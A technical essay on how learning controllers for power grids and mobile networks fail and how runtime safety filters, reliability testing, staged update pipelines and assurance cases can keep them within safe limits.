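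A later approach filters the controller's output. *Safe Learning and Control with 𝓛1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) presents a design in which the estimates can change quickly, but a low-pass filter keeps their fast changes from reaching the plant, where they might excite unmodelled dynamics. The design has a calculated margin for time delay. Pilots have tested it on a Learjet modified to mimic aircraft that handle badly, and Hovakimyan, who helped develop the method, reports that it restored safe handling.

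The cap is the easiest of these for an assessor to check in a plant this simple. Engineers can test the plant with the gain fixed at 10 and at a few lower values, and know that slow adaptation will never take the gain outside that range. The dead zone and the leak set no fixed limit, because the gain's final value depends on the disturbance.

### Conditions that were absent from training

These remedies are hard to apply to a neural network. An engineer can find the highest stable value of a single gain, but a network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights together, and no one weight has its own safe limit. Designers more often restrict the network's output with a safety filter. The network can also fail in ways that a one-parameter controller cannot, for example in situations missing from its training data.

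In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained a policy on a small simulated transmission grid and then froze it. Under normal conditions, the policy kept the grid running for an average of 164 of 200 time steps. When Malik forced a line out of service, the average fell to 50 steps, and the average peak loading on the worst line rose from 92 to 121 per cent of its limit.

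The grid would have been harder to run after an outage under any controller, and the paper does not report how long it survives if the controller does nothing. But when a safety filter blocked actions that a quick simulation predicted would overload a line, survival after an outage rose to 158 steps, so much of the damage probably came from the policy's own choices. The unfiltered policy also lasted all 200 steps on a much larger grid that it had never seen, so a policy does not necessarily fail in a setting that looks very different from its training data.

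These numbers are tentative, because the paper averages the outage results over only 20 runs and its text still includes an instruction to replace two figures with the real charts. All the tests also used frozen policies. A controller that updated in service might learn to cope with outages, but only after operating the grid badly through some of them.

### An objective that omits a constraint

The gain-drift example has an incomplete objective. Its rule responds only to the size of the error and has no term for the delay or the shrinking stability margin.

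It is also easy to omit a constraint when defining safety for a learned policy. Malik lists voltage limits among the constraints whose violation can trigger cascading failures, but the paper's formal definition of safety covers only the thermal limits of lines. A policy could satisfy that definition and still leave customers with a voltage outside the legal range.

A target set as an average can also leave out something the operator cares about. Suppose an operator sets a controller to save electricity at a base station while keeping the average download speed above 18 megabits a second. The controller reduces transmission power until 95 phones get 20 megabits each and five phones at the edge of the cell get nothing. The average is 19, so the controller has met its target, but five people can't make a call because the operator didn't include coverage in the objective.

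Penalising each violation gives limited protection because, as Malik points out, a policy can still select a heavily penalised action while it is exploring or in a situation it has not met before. Testers can look for the gaps that a frozen policy exploits, but a policy that is still training in service may find a new gap after testing ends.

### Exploration on a live plant

The trial and error in reinforcement learning reflects the same need for persistent excitation. Annaswamy notes that the accuracy of one common reinforcement-learning method depends on this condition.

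The harm depends on what the actions are. Malik's policy can either do nothing or disconnect a single line, so it has 60 possible actions on the larger test grid, which has 59 lines. An untrained network that chose among them with equal probability would disconnect a line in 59 decisions out of 60. Nobody would permit this on a real grid, and the O-RAN Alliance bans untrained models in mobile networks for the same reason.

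Training offline first makes bad actions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Malik's policy turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. If a radio controller made ten decisions a second and explored in one of every thousand, it would take 864 exploratory actions a day. If one in a hundred of those interrupted someone's service, customers would notice eight or nine interruptions a day.

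An operator can turn exploration off. The controller then learns only from the actions it already prefers, which causes a problem of its own.

### Training on data the controller produced

Once a controller is in service, its own actions shape the data it collects, and a model fitted to that data can reverse cause and effect. Suppose sunshine raises the voltage on a feeder by *w*, and each unit of absorbed reactive power *q* lowers it by 0.5. The voltage deviation is then *y* = *w* − 0.5*q*. The controller sets *q* = 2*y*, so it absorbs more when the voltage is higher.

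Every recorded point then lies exactly on the line *y* = 0.5*q*. A model fitted to these points will predict that each unit of reactive power absorbed raises the voltage by 0.5, when it actually lowers it by 0.5. More data of the same kind will not correct the error, because the model already fits perfectly. If the operator retrains on these logs and deploys the result, the new controller will respond to high voltage by supplying reactive power, which pushes the voltage higher. Small random changes to *q*, unrelated to the sunshine, would let an engineer separate the effect of *q* from that of the sunshine, but they are a form of exploration.

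The data can also become narrower with each round of training. A controller that balances load in a mobile network by moving phones between cells, for example, might learn to avoid a cell that performs badly for a week because of a faulty cable. After technicians replace the cable, the controller still sends no phones to that cell, so it collects no evidence that the cell has recovered. The neighbouring cells stay overloaded, and the only logged data on the cell's performance still supports avoiding it.

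Networks that retrain automatically when performance drops are especially vulnerable to both problems. Each new model learns from logs that the previous model influenced, and a test on held-out data from those logs will repeat the error.

### Forgetting rare events

Controllers that learn continually must give recent data more weight to follow a changing plant. A common scheme reduces the weight of old data exponentially. With a time constant of 30 days, data from a storm 11 months ago carry about one sixty-thousandth the weight of today's data. By the next storm season, the controller retains almost nothing it learned from the last one. In the example, leakage likewise erased from the gain what the controller had learned about a disturbance that had gone away.

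Neural networks can forget without any such scheme. A network uses the same weights to respond to normal conditions and to a short circuit, so an update that improves the first response can damage the second. Average accuracy will not show the damage. Suppose a certain kind of fault is present for a total of ten minutes a year, and the model starts out equally accurate during faults and in normal operation. An update that cut the error in normal operation by 1 per cent could make the error during faults 500 times larger and still lower the yearly average error.

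Keeping a permanent store of rare cases and including them in every update reduces the problem. But someone has to decide what belongs in the store, and old recordings become less useful as the network changes. For example, a recording of a storm from before a feeder had solar panels is only a rough guide to the next storm.

### Corrupted data

Bad data can set off any of these failures, whether it comes from a faulty meter or an attacker. Berkeley Lab's *Securing Automated, Adaptive Learning-Driven Cyber-Physical System Processes*, a project description, lists power outages among the possible results of tainted training data. As with the wrongly scaled voltage sensor, the harm can outlast the bad readings. It can also grow. In a controller that accumulates its errors, even a slight bias can build up in the parameters for as long as the bias lasts, just as a constant disturbance of 0.5 took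 the gain from 2 to 15. Each reading can look normal while this happens, so checking readings one at a time is not enough.

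## Can it be kept within safe limits whatever it learns?

Engineers can limit what a neural network's output does to the plant by using runtime assurance, in which a verified component checks, corrects or replaces the learning controller's actions before they take effect. This suits controllers that update while running, because the checking component stays the same and can be verified once, even if the learner changes every day. The learner's parameters may still drift, as the gain did in the earlier example, but the drift should no longer produce a dangerous action.

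Malik describes safety under one such design as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". This holds if the checking component has an accurate model of the plant, accurate measurements and enough control over the plant, but any of these can be missing. None of the experiments below ran on a live grid or mobile network. All were simulations except one, which used a walking robot.

### Safety as a training objective

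A developer could instead try to train a policy that is safe by itself. Safe reinforcement learning does this by adding limits to the policy's training objective. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys seven uses in power systems, including frequency control, voltage control and restoring supply to critical customers. Typical limits keep voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value and, on a 60-hertz grid, frequency between 59.8 and 60.2 hertz.

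Many of these methods limit violations on average. One version caps the expected total violation over time, which Jin considers suitable for gradual effects such as battery wear. A stricter version caps the expected violation at every moment. Even so, if a utility checked a feeder's voltage every minute and accepted violations 1 per cent of the time, customers could have the wrong voltage for about 14 minutes a day.

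In *Learning When to Act* (2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pendulums and drones. A policy trained with a penalty on average violations still broke hard safety limits at rates of up to 35 per cent. Their own design checks each action and hands control to a precomputed backup when the next state would be too close to a limit. An average also gives rare events little weight, and *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists the need for robust performance in rare but critical contingencies among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real grids. Jin notes that power applications typically put a safety layer over the learned policy or use the Simplex architecture.

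### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented Simplex in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they run. It has a learning controller, a baseline controller and a switching rule. The rule depends on whether the plant is *recoverable*, meaning that the baseline controller could take over now and keep it safe from then on. Each control step goes as follows:

1. The learning controller proposes an action.
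2. The switching rule calculates where that action would take the plant by the next step.
3. If the plant would stay safe and recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over until the plant has a comfortable margin again.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a microgrid, a small local grid that can run with or without the main one. The controllers set a solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kilovolts. The learning controller was a neural network, and the baseline was a droop controller, a simple proportional rule common in power systems. The microgrid ran on RTDS, a real-time power simulator, in steps of 3.2 milliseconds.

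Damare and colleagues constructed a barrier certificate to prove which states are recoverable. This is a function *h* of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall through zero while the baseline controller is running. Any state where *h* is above zero is therefore recoverable. The switching rule estimates *h* one step ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible error in this estimate. The baseline controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the plant could leave, within one step, the region where the error calculation is valid.

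The rule for handing control back to the learning controller is a rule of thumb. It needs no proof, because the switching rule will remove the controller again if it returns too early.

To see whether the rule switched too early, Damare and colleagues used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the baseline took control about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. The voltage was then only 0.46 per cent below the limit on average, so the rule left the learning controller almost the whole safe range. An operator's decision to fall back is a separate and much slower safeguard, since no person could react in 9 milliseconds.

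The trained network was faster than the baseline, settling the voltage in about 68 milliseconds instead of 102 in the simplest of three configurations. The switching rule never acted in ordinary runs. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for those where the network would act unsafely, and found 8, 6 and 5 in the three configurations. The network alone broke the voltage limit when started from any of these 19 states, and Simplex prevented every violation.

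The study also retrained the network at runtime, using the new data while the baseline was in control. On average, retraining finished about 0.3 milliseconds after the plant was ready for the network to resume control. The retrained networks still failed from some of the 19 states when the baseline had been in control only briefly, but from none when it had been in control for longer. Partial repairs were tolerable under Simplex because a network that was still faulty would only trigger another switch to the baseline.

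However, the proof assumes that the plant model is exact. Damare and colleagues derived *h* from a mathematical model whose voltages differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21 per cent. Their error term covers the approximation in predicting *h*, not this mismatch. The mismatch was small because the model was based on the simulated microgrid, and a real microgrid would probably differ more from its model. Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertain dynamics to future work.

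### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learner's action entirely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction, and so provides a safety filter. Let *h* now be the margin between the plant and its limit. The filter applies a rule about how fast the plant may use up that margin:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now), with γ above 0 and no greater than 1.

The filter allows the proposed action if it satisfies the rule and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. With a γ of one half, each step can use at most half of the remaining margin, so the plant can approach its limit but never cross it.

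For example, suppose a feeder's voltage is 1.03 per unit (1.03 times its nominal value) and its limit is 1.05. Each unit of added reactive power raises the voltage by 0.05. The learner proposes adding 0.6 units, which would raise the voltage to 1.06. The margin is 0.02, and the filter allows a rise of half that, 0.01. It therefore cuts the action to 0.2 units, which brings the voltage to 1.04.

Now suppose that someone opens a switch elsewhere on the network, which triples the sensitivity to 0.15. The learner behaves as before, but the filter still assumes 0.05, so it allows 0.2 units and the voltage rises to 1.06, the level the filter was supposed to prevent.

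What happens next depends on the size of the model error. The results in the table apply if the learner proposes 0.6 units at every step and the inverter can absorb reactive power whenever the filter requires it.

| Step | Voltage if the true sensitivity is 0.05 | If it is 0.15 | If it is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| 1 | 1.040 | 1.060 | 1.080 |
| 2 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.005 |
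| 3 | 1.048 | 1.053 | 1.118 |

If the true sensitivity is *r* times the assumed one, each step multiplies the margin by 1 − *r*γ. When γ is one half, the filter keeps the voltage within its limit as long as the true sensitivity is no more than twice the assumed one. Between two and four times, the voltage crosses the limit repeatedly, by a smaller amount each time. Above four times, the swings grow, and the filter itself makes the feeder unstable.

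Lowering γ makes the filter more tolerant of errors in the modelled sensitivity. With γ at one quarter, it could tolerate a true sensitivity four times the modelled value, but the learner could use only a quarter of the margin at each step. Another remedy is an explicit allowance for model error. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a robustness margin *c* from the predicted *h* before applying the rule. In the example, a *c* of about 0.0067 would cut the action to 0.067 units, and the voltage would reach 1.04 even with the tripled sensitivity. If no switching event had occurred and the sensitivity were still 0.05, the voltage would reach only 1.033, and the learner would still lose two thirds of its permitted action.

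The designer must also prove that every safe state offers at least one action that satisfies the rule. This is hard when a plant has several limits, because the action that protects one may break another. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list infeasibility and deadlock as the main open problems for hard barrier filters. In a deadlock, the plant is safe but stuck, because the filter cancels whatever the learner does to make progress. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points, endless oscillations and trajectories that grow without bound under these filters, all of which can occur while the plant stays within its stated limit.

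Power grids pose a further difficulty for barrier functions, which usually apply to quantities that change smoothly according to a differential equation, such as a generator's speed. In many grid models, the power flows across the whole network instantly determine the voltage at a substation. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), work on barrier functions for power systems has largely not been integrated with these power-flow constraints, limits on such voltages or formal verification. The paper addresses this by combining a filter that runs online with a reachability analysis, which calculates every state that the filtered system could enter.

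### Shields that simulate an action first

A shield simulates the proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. This works for actions that a filter cannot shrink, such as opening a switch. The safety filter in Malik's grid simulations was a shield that simulated one step ahead.

This kind of shield protects less well against a wrong model than the barrier rule does, because it can let the learner use the whole margin at once. In the voltage example, it would reject 0.6 units but accept 0.4, which should bring the voltage to exactly 1.05. With the tripled sensitivity, the voltage would reach 1.09.

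The designer must also prove that the shield always has a safe substitute. In Malik's main text, the shield selects the closest action that passes the test, while in the appendix it substitutes doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe only if the grid would stay within its limits without intervention, which may not be true after a line fails.

Malik's results do not support the claim that safety is independent of the policy. After forced outages, the shield overrode an ordinary learned policy about 24 times per run, yet the peak load on the most heavily loaded line still averaged 114 per cent of its limit. Without an outage, a trained policy behind the shield kept the grid running for 188 of 200 steps, compared with 102 for a random policy behind a shield. The gap would have been smaller if the protection had worked equally well with any policy.

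The best results came from a policy that chose among predefined switching moves. With the shield, it survived every outage run and kept the average peak loading to 85 per cent. The shield vetoed a move only about once every four runs, so most of the improvement must have come from better proposals. The predefined moves may be the more useful lesson for a utility, because engineers can study a short list of switching actions in advance.

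### Predictive safety filters

Some actions are harmless now but leave no safe option later. Suppose a battery holds 5 megawatt-hours, and a feeder will need 4 of them to stay within its limits during the evening peak. At four o'clock, a learner proposes to sell 2 megawatt-hours. A shield that checks only the next step allows the sale, because nothing is overloaded then. A predictive safety filter checks far enough ahead to include the evening peak, so it cuts the sale to 1 megawatt-hour and keeps the 4 that the feeder will need.

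The filter does this by searching for a plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the learner's proposal, keeps the plant within its limits at every later step, and ends in a state from which a baseline controller is known to keep the plant safe. The filter carries out only the first action and stores the rest. At the next step it searches again from the new state. If it finds no new plan, it follows the stored one, which still keeps the plant safe.

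The designer must therefore prove that the baseline controller can hold the plant safely once the plan ends, and that the stored plan stays valid despite disturbances. The filter must also finish its search within the control period, or at least have the stored plan ready when time runs out.

Simulating actions before taking them does not by itself guarantee that a learning controller stays within safe limits. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added a predictive filter to a learned driving policy. The filter simulates candidate steering rates over a short distance and selects the admissible one closest to the policy's proposal. In normal driving, the filter made almost no difference. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 metres off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. The paper therefore describes it as a practical filter,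 not a formal safety certificate.

| Design | What it does with an unsafe proposal | What engineers must prove | What they must know about the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Hands control to the baseline | The baseline keeps the plant safe from every state in which it may take over | The plant's behaviour under the baseline, and how far any action can move it in one step |
| Control barrier function | Makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule | Every safe state has an available action that satisfies the rule | How the margin responds to each action, with a bound on the error |
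| Shield | Blocks it and substitutes another action | A safe substitute always exists | A simulation accurate for as far ahead as the shield looks |
| Predictive safety filter | Finds the nearest action that leaves a safe way back | The plan ends in a state that the baseline can hold, and the stored plan stays valid | A model accurate over the whole plan, with a bound on disturbances |

None of these four proofs depends on the learner's weights, so updating the learner at runtime does not invalidate them. However, a change to the power or telecommunications network can invalidate all four, even if the learner has not been updated for years.

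### Bad measurements and weak actuators

A filter enforces its limit on the measured voltage, which may differ from the true voltage. With the wrongly scaled sensor described earlier, the true voltage would already be above the limit at a reading of 1.03, and the filter in the example would still allow another 0.2 units of reactive power.

If a filter shares its sensors with the learner, a sensor error can affect both at once. The attack tests by Damare and colleagues did not cover this case, because they started the microgrid in states where the network acted badly but the switching rule still had correct information. A separate sensor for the checking component would help, provided the two sensors did not share a fault.

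Actuator limits are a problem even when the model and measurements are perfect. After the tripled sensitivity pushed the voltage to 1.06, the filter in the example computed a reduction of 0.1 units. If the inverter had only 0.02 units of range left, the voltage would fall only to 1.057, still above the limit.

A grid's equipment can have too little capacity for any controller to keep the voltage within safe limits. In *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2023) simulated a 56-bus feeder on which each device could supply or absorb up to 0.24 megavars of reactive power. They chose 0.24 because, in their linear model, even a controller with perfect knowledge of the future would have needed 0.238. An earlier study had allowed only 0.2, which would have been too little for any algorithm to keep the voltage within its limits all day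 on their data.

Haroon and colleagues avoid the problem by having the backup take over early, while the actuators still have range to spare. On their simulated pendulum, the handover comes 1.9 degrees before the angle at which the backup would reach full force. For their most complex plant, a drone with 12 state variables, the proof for the backup did not hold at the control interval they chose. The drone still flew well and the backup never had to intervene, which is good evidence for the learned policy but means the backup was not tested.

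### Filters that act locally on a shared network

Suppose three inverters connect to the feeder at the same point, each with its own learner and filter. Each filter uses the correct sensitivity of 0.05, measures a voltage of 1.03, and lets its inverter add 0.2 units. Together the inverters add 0.6 units, and the voltage rises to 1.06. Each filter has followed its rule and has an accurate model of its own inverter, but none of the models includes the other two inverters.

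A central filter could divide the margin among the inverters, but it would need fast communication and a model of the whole network. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) study this trade-off for grid frequency in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*. Their ideal filter solves a single optimisation for all the inverters with system-wide data. They approximate it with a simple update at each inverter that uses only the local frequency and how fast it is changing.

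They then calculate how far the grid could depart from the path it would take under the ideal filter, and use this to estimate possible limit violations. The result depends on the filter's speed, its starting point, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimates. They also analyse what happens when inverters run out of spare power. This kind of estimate is more useful to an assessor than a proof of perfect safety for a filter that cannot be installed.

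Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese also tested the filter well. They designed it with a simplified model and tested it on a much more detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus grid, so the test could reveal failures caused by things the simplified model leaves out.

The theory behind this is new. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026), which appeared in March, is by its own account the first work to calculate how much safety such local filters lose over time. Some networks may allow stronger local guarantees. *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a decentralised design with barrier limits on each converter's voltage and on the current to the load. That result is for direct-current microgrids and does not necessarily apply to an ordinary feeder.

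### Updating the model and its uncertainty together

If a wrong model is the main weakness, the checking component could learn too. To do this safely, it has to track both its best estimate of the model and how uncertain that estimate is.

In the feeder example, the filter might have only a range for the sensitivity, from 0.05 to 0.15. It would then use the worst case, 0.15, and limit the action to 0.067 units. If that action is taken and the voltage rises from 1.03 to 1.04, when other causes can move it by at most 0.001 in one step, the true sensitivity must be at least 0.135, and the filter can discard most of the range. If the voltage had risen only to about 1.033, the filter could have discarded the high values instead and allowed the learner larger actions. An action of 0.005 units would have revealed nothing about the sensitivity because its effect would have been smaller than the background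 changes, so persistent excitation is needed here too.

Yeh and colleagues do the same for a whole feeder whose layout is uncertain. Their controller starts with a set of possible grid models and an upper bound on the background changes. At each step, it rules out every combination that contradicts the measurements so far, selects one of the rest, and then calculates an action that would keep the voltages within limits for every model close to the selected one. If a voltage leaves its limits anyway, the selected model must have been wrong by more than a known amount, so the controller can rule out a large part of the set, and this can happen only a finite number of times.

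The guarantee therefore allows some violations, up to a limit that can be enormous. The limit includes a factor that grows with the number of unknown sensitivities, and a 56-bus feeder has 1,540 of them. For the simple selection method used in the experiments, the published formula gives a factor about 2,460 digits long. Yeh and colleagues report that the method performs far better than this worst case, and in their simulations the controller narrowed down the possible models quickly enough to keep the feeder stable. An operator would have to rely on those simulations, because the proven limit is too large to be useful.

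The proof also treats the true sensitivities as constant. Yeh and colleagues say the method can handle unknown changes in the network's layout, but measurements from before a switching event could rule out the model that is correct after it. The controller would need to detect the event and discard its old data. *Safe and Scalable Learning-Based Control* (Yu, 2025) applies uncertainty sets built from real-time data to systems that change over time, which is closer to what a feeder requires.

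Topcu and Thorpe track uncertainty statistically and report that this makes their controller less cautious than one designed for a fixed range of models. Their range of plausible models is only as accurate as the filter's assumptions about noise, whereas Yeh and colleagues need only a bound on the disturbances.

In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) go further and rebuild the baseline controller. They argue that a Simplex baseline is fixed and will fail if the plant no longer matches its model. When the plant leaves a preset safe region, which lies inside the true safety limits, a coordinator uses the latest sensor readings to update a simple physical model. It then calculates a new baseline controller from that model and puts it in charge for a set number of steps. The coordinator also corrects the learner's training data by replacing the unsafe action with the one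 the baseline took.

When Cao and colleagues added unfamiliar friction and disturbances to a simulated cart with a balancing pole, a version with a fixed baseline left the safety limits, while the version that rebuilt its baseline stayed within them. A real four-legged robot kept learning and stayed within its speed and height limits while they kicked it, dropped weights of about 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) on its back and disrupted its computing. They also tested a different robot in simulation, with ice, uneven ground and noisy sensor data.

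Cao and colleagues say that their design guarantees safety against "unknown unknowns". Their proof assumes that the error in the updated model stays within a certain bound and that the sensors, computers and mechanical parts all work, so it covers only disturbances that are at least partly known. The robot experiments are encouraging because they went somewhat beyond these assumptions, but a few tests with kicks and dropped weights cannot establish a guarantee.

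Updating the checking component at runtime also means that engineers can no longer verify it once and leave it unchanged, which was part of its original advantage. They have to verify the update rule instead, as in classical adaptive control. The rule must also be fast enough for the plant. Cao and colleagues need 10 to 40 milliseconds to calculate a new baseline, which they consider negligible for their robots. On the simulated microgrid, that would be about 3 to 12 control steps, and the switching rule there acted only about three steps before a violation.

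## How can an update be approved before it takes control?

A safety filter limits the damage that a bad update can do, but someone still has to decide whether the update should go live. For most learning controllers, an update is not in use long enough to collect the natural evidence for that decision, which is a long record of running without a dangerous failure.

Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators have faced this problem the longest, so most of the evidence below comes from their fields. The worked examples are calculations, and the only record from a live network is an old one from telephone switches.

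### How many hours of testing a claim needs

Suppose a utility wants to show that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. If these failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a controller with a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing it without failing. Setting e^(−*t*/10,000) = 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. If the controller fails once during the test, the utility needs a longer test.

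This target is modest compared with those in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, which sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, even the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this in the same way would take 34 years, and showing that a function meets the highest level would take about 34,000 years.

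A utility could collect 30,000 hours of operation in 12.5 days by running 100 identical controllers side by side. But if they all run on the same network during the same mild fortnight, none of them will have been tested in a storm. If each controller learns from its own site, they also stop being identical, and their hours can no longer be pooled as evidence about any one of them.

Testing many copies in parallel is still too slow to demonstrate the reliability aircraft need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also examine fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would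 have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports diminishing returns from testing at much lower levels of reliability. In its data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the large bugs appear early and the remaining ones rarely appear.

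### What an update does to the record

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see only one way to become confident in a fix: running the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until the large outage of 15 January 1990, which came from a fault in a recent software update. The years of good service were evidence about the earlier software, not the update.

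A controller that updates every day collects only 24 hours of evidence per version. At 95 per cent confidence, 24 failure-free hours support a claim of less than one failure in 8 hours. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for an observer who knows nothing else about the system. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of running another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After one failure-free day, the controller would therefore have a 3 per cent chance of running for the next 30 days without failure.

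Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if the probability of failure varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. A changing system therefore needs even more testing than a fixed one.

### Evidence that can carry over

In practice, engineers know a good deal about a controller before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such knowledge counts if it has a scientific basis. But they show that an assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must more or less have believed it at the start.

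Engineers build trust in conventional machinery by changing one weak part at a time and leaving each new design in service long enough to establish a record. This approach can work for software only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Changing one gain within a tested range might meet that condition, but retraining a whole neural network doesn't, because it can alter the response to every input.

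In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that the limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the available evidence. They reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit, and they would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in each claim.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to treat that confidence cautiously. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that an updated controller fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the controller always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 1.1 per cent, eleven times the expert's figure, so a small doubt about an update can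 outweigh a long record from before it.

A fixed safety filter allows a more useful division of the evidence. The target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours follows from two easier claims:

- The learner proposes a dangerous action less than once in 100 hours. This takes 300 hours without such a proposal, and each new version has to show it again.
- The filter misses fewer than one dangerous action in 100. This takes 300 successful interventions in tests, and it carries over from version to version because the filter stays the same.

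Each version then needs 12.5 days of evidence instead of 3.4 years. Overall confidence is lower, because two claims that each have 95 per cent confidence guarantee only 90 per cent confidence that both hold.

The calculation also assumes that the filter works as well on the learner's real mistakes as it did in the tests. In discussing separately written programs that back each other up, Littlewood and Strigini explain why this may be false. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely than usual to make the other fail too. A switching event that causes the learner to make a mistake may also have made the filter's model wrong, so the 300 test interventions need to include such events.

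### An update pipeline

CISA advises operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple tests allow quick changes, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. The pipeline below arranges ordinary software release practices in that order. Its thresholds are examples, and an operator should set its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | What engineers do | What opens the gate | What the stage can miss |
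|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the data, code, settings and a fingerprint of the new version | A second engineer can rebuild the same version from the record | Errors in the data |
| Replay | Feed past events to the new version | No dangerous proposals in a sealed set of past storms and faults | How the plant would have responded |
| Simulation | Create rare events, such as two lines lost at once | The plant stays within its limits in every listed case | Anything the simulator leaves out |
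| Hardware in the loop | Connect the real controller to a simulated plant | It meets its deadlines, and fallback works when communications fail | Site wiring, worn equipment and local staff |
| Shadow mode | Run on live measurements with the outputs disconnected | 300 hours without a dangerous proposal | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| A few sites | Let it control them, with the baseline controller ready | Measured limits hold, and the filter acts no more often than predicted | Interactions between many updated sites |
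| Wider release | Add sites in stages | Each stage matches the prediction made for it | Events rarer than the length of the release |

Replay needs real logs, but CISA tells operators to avoid exposing production data in test environments. Operators therefore have to remove sensitive details from the logs or protect the replay system as carefully as the live one.

Simulation saves the most time when a controller makes decisions slowly. If a controller makes one decision an hour and the simulator needs 0.1 seconds for each, 30,000 hours of operation can be simulated in 50 minutes. A radio controller that makes ten decisions a second would gain nothing at the same simulator speed. Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually need more computing for each decision, and that checking whether each answer was right also takes time. Littlewood and Strigini add that once long simulated tests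 become practical, the main doubt concerns the test equipment and the rule for what counts as a failure.

Shadow mode tests the new version only under the conditions that the existing controller produces. If the existing controller holds a feeder at 1.01 times its nominal voltage, the trial doesn't test how the new version handles the 1.04 that its own actions might have caused. A learner that keeps updating in shadow mode also trains on the results of another controller's actions, and it changes during the trial. Engineers should freeze the new version for the trial and check its fingerprint before they connect its outputs.

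### Why a staged release can miss a fault

Some faults depend on how many sites have the update. Suppose 100 inverters share a feeder, and at each step every inverter corrects part of the voltage deviation it measures. Each inverter corrects 0.8 per cent of the deviation with the old version and 2.5 per cent with the new one.

| Inverters updated | Combined correction | Deviation left after one step |
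|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |
| 25 | 122.5% | 22.5%, in the opposite direction |
| 50 | 165% | 65%, in the opposite direction |
| 75 | 207.5% | 107.5%, in the opposite direction |
| 100 | 250% | 150%, in the opposite direction |

With 10 inverters running the update, it looks like a clear improvement. With 50, the voltage swings back and forth but settles. With 71 or more, each swing is larger than the last, even though no individual inverter has changed since it passed its own test.

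A mobile network could have the same problem if a new version relieved busy cells by sending phones to neighbouring cells. This would work while the neighbours ran the old version and had spare capacity, but would stop working once they were all sending phones away too.

Engineers can look for these faults by simulating the complete rollout before the first site goes live. They can also update every inverter on one feeder before updating a tenth of the inverters on every feeder, which tests the full density while exposing few customers to the update. Finally, they can check the trend in the results as well as whether each result passes. In the example, a straight line through the combined corrections at 10 and 25 inverters predicts the instability at about 71 inverters.

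### An assurance case for a system that changes

An assurance case explains why the evidence justifies putting a system into use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For a controller that changes, the case also needs to state how long each claim holds. Claims about the update process or the fixed parts last through many updates, while claims about a particular version expire when that version is replaced.

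| Claim | How long it lasts | Supporting evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No version takes control without passing every gate | Until the pipeline changes | Audits and attempts to bypass the gates | A running version whose fingerprint is not in the record |
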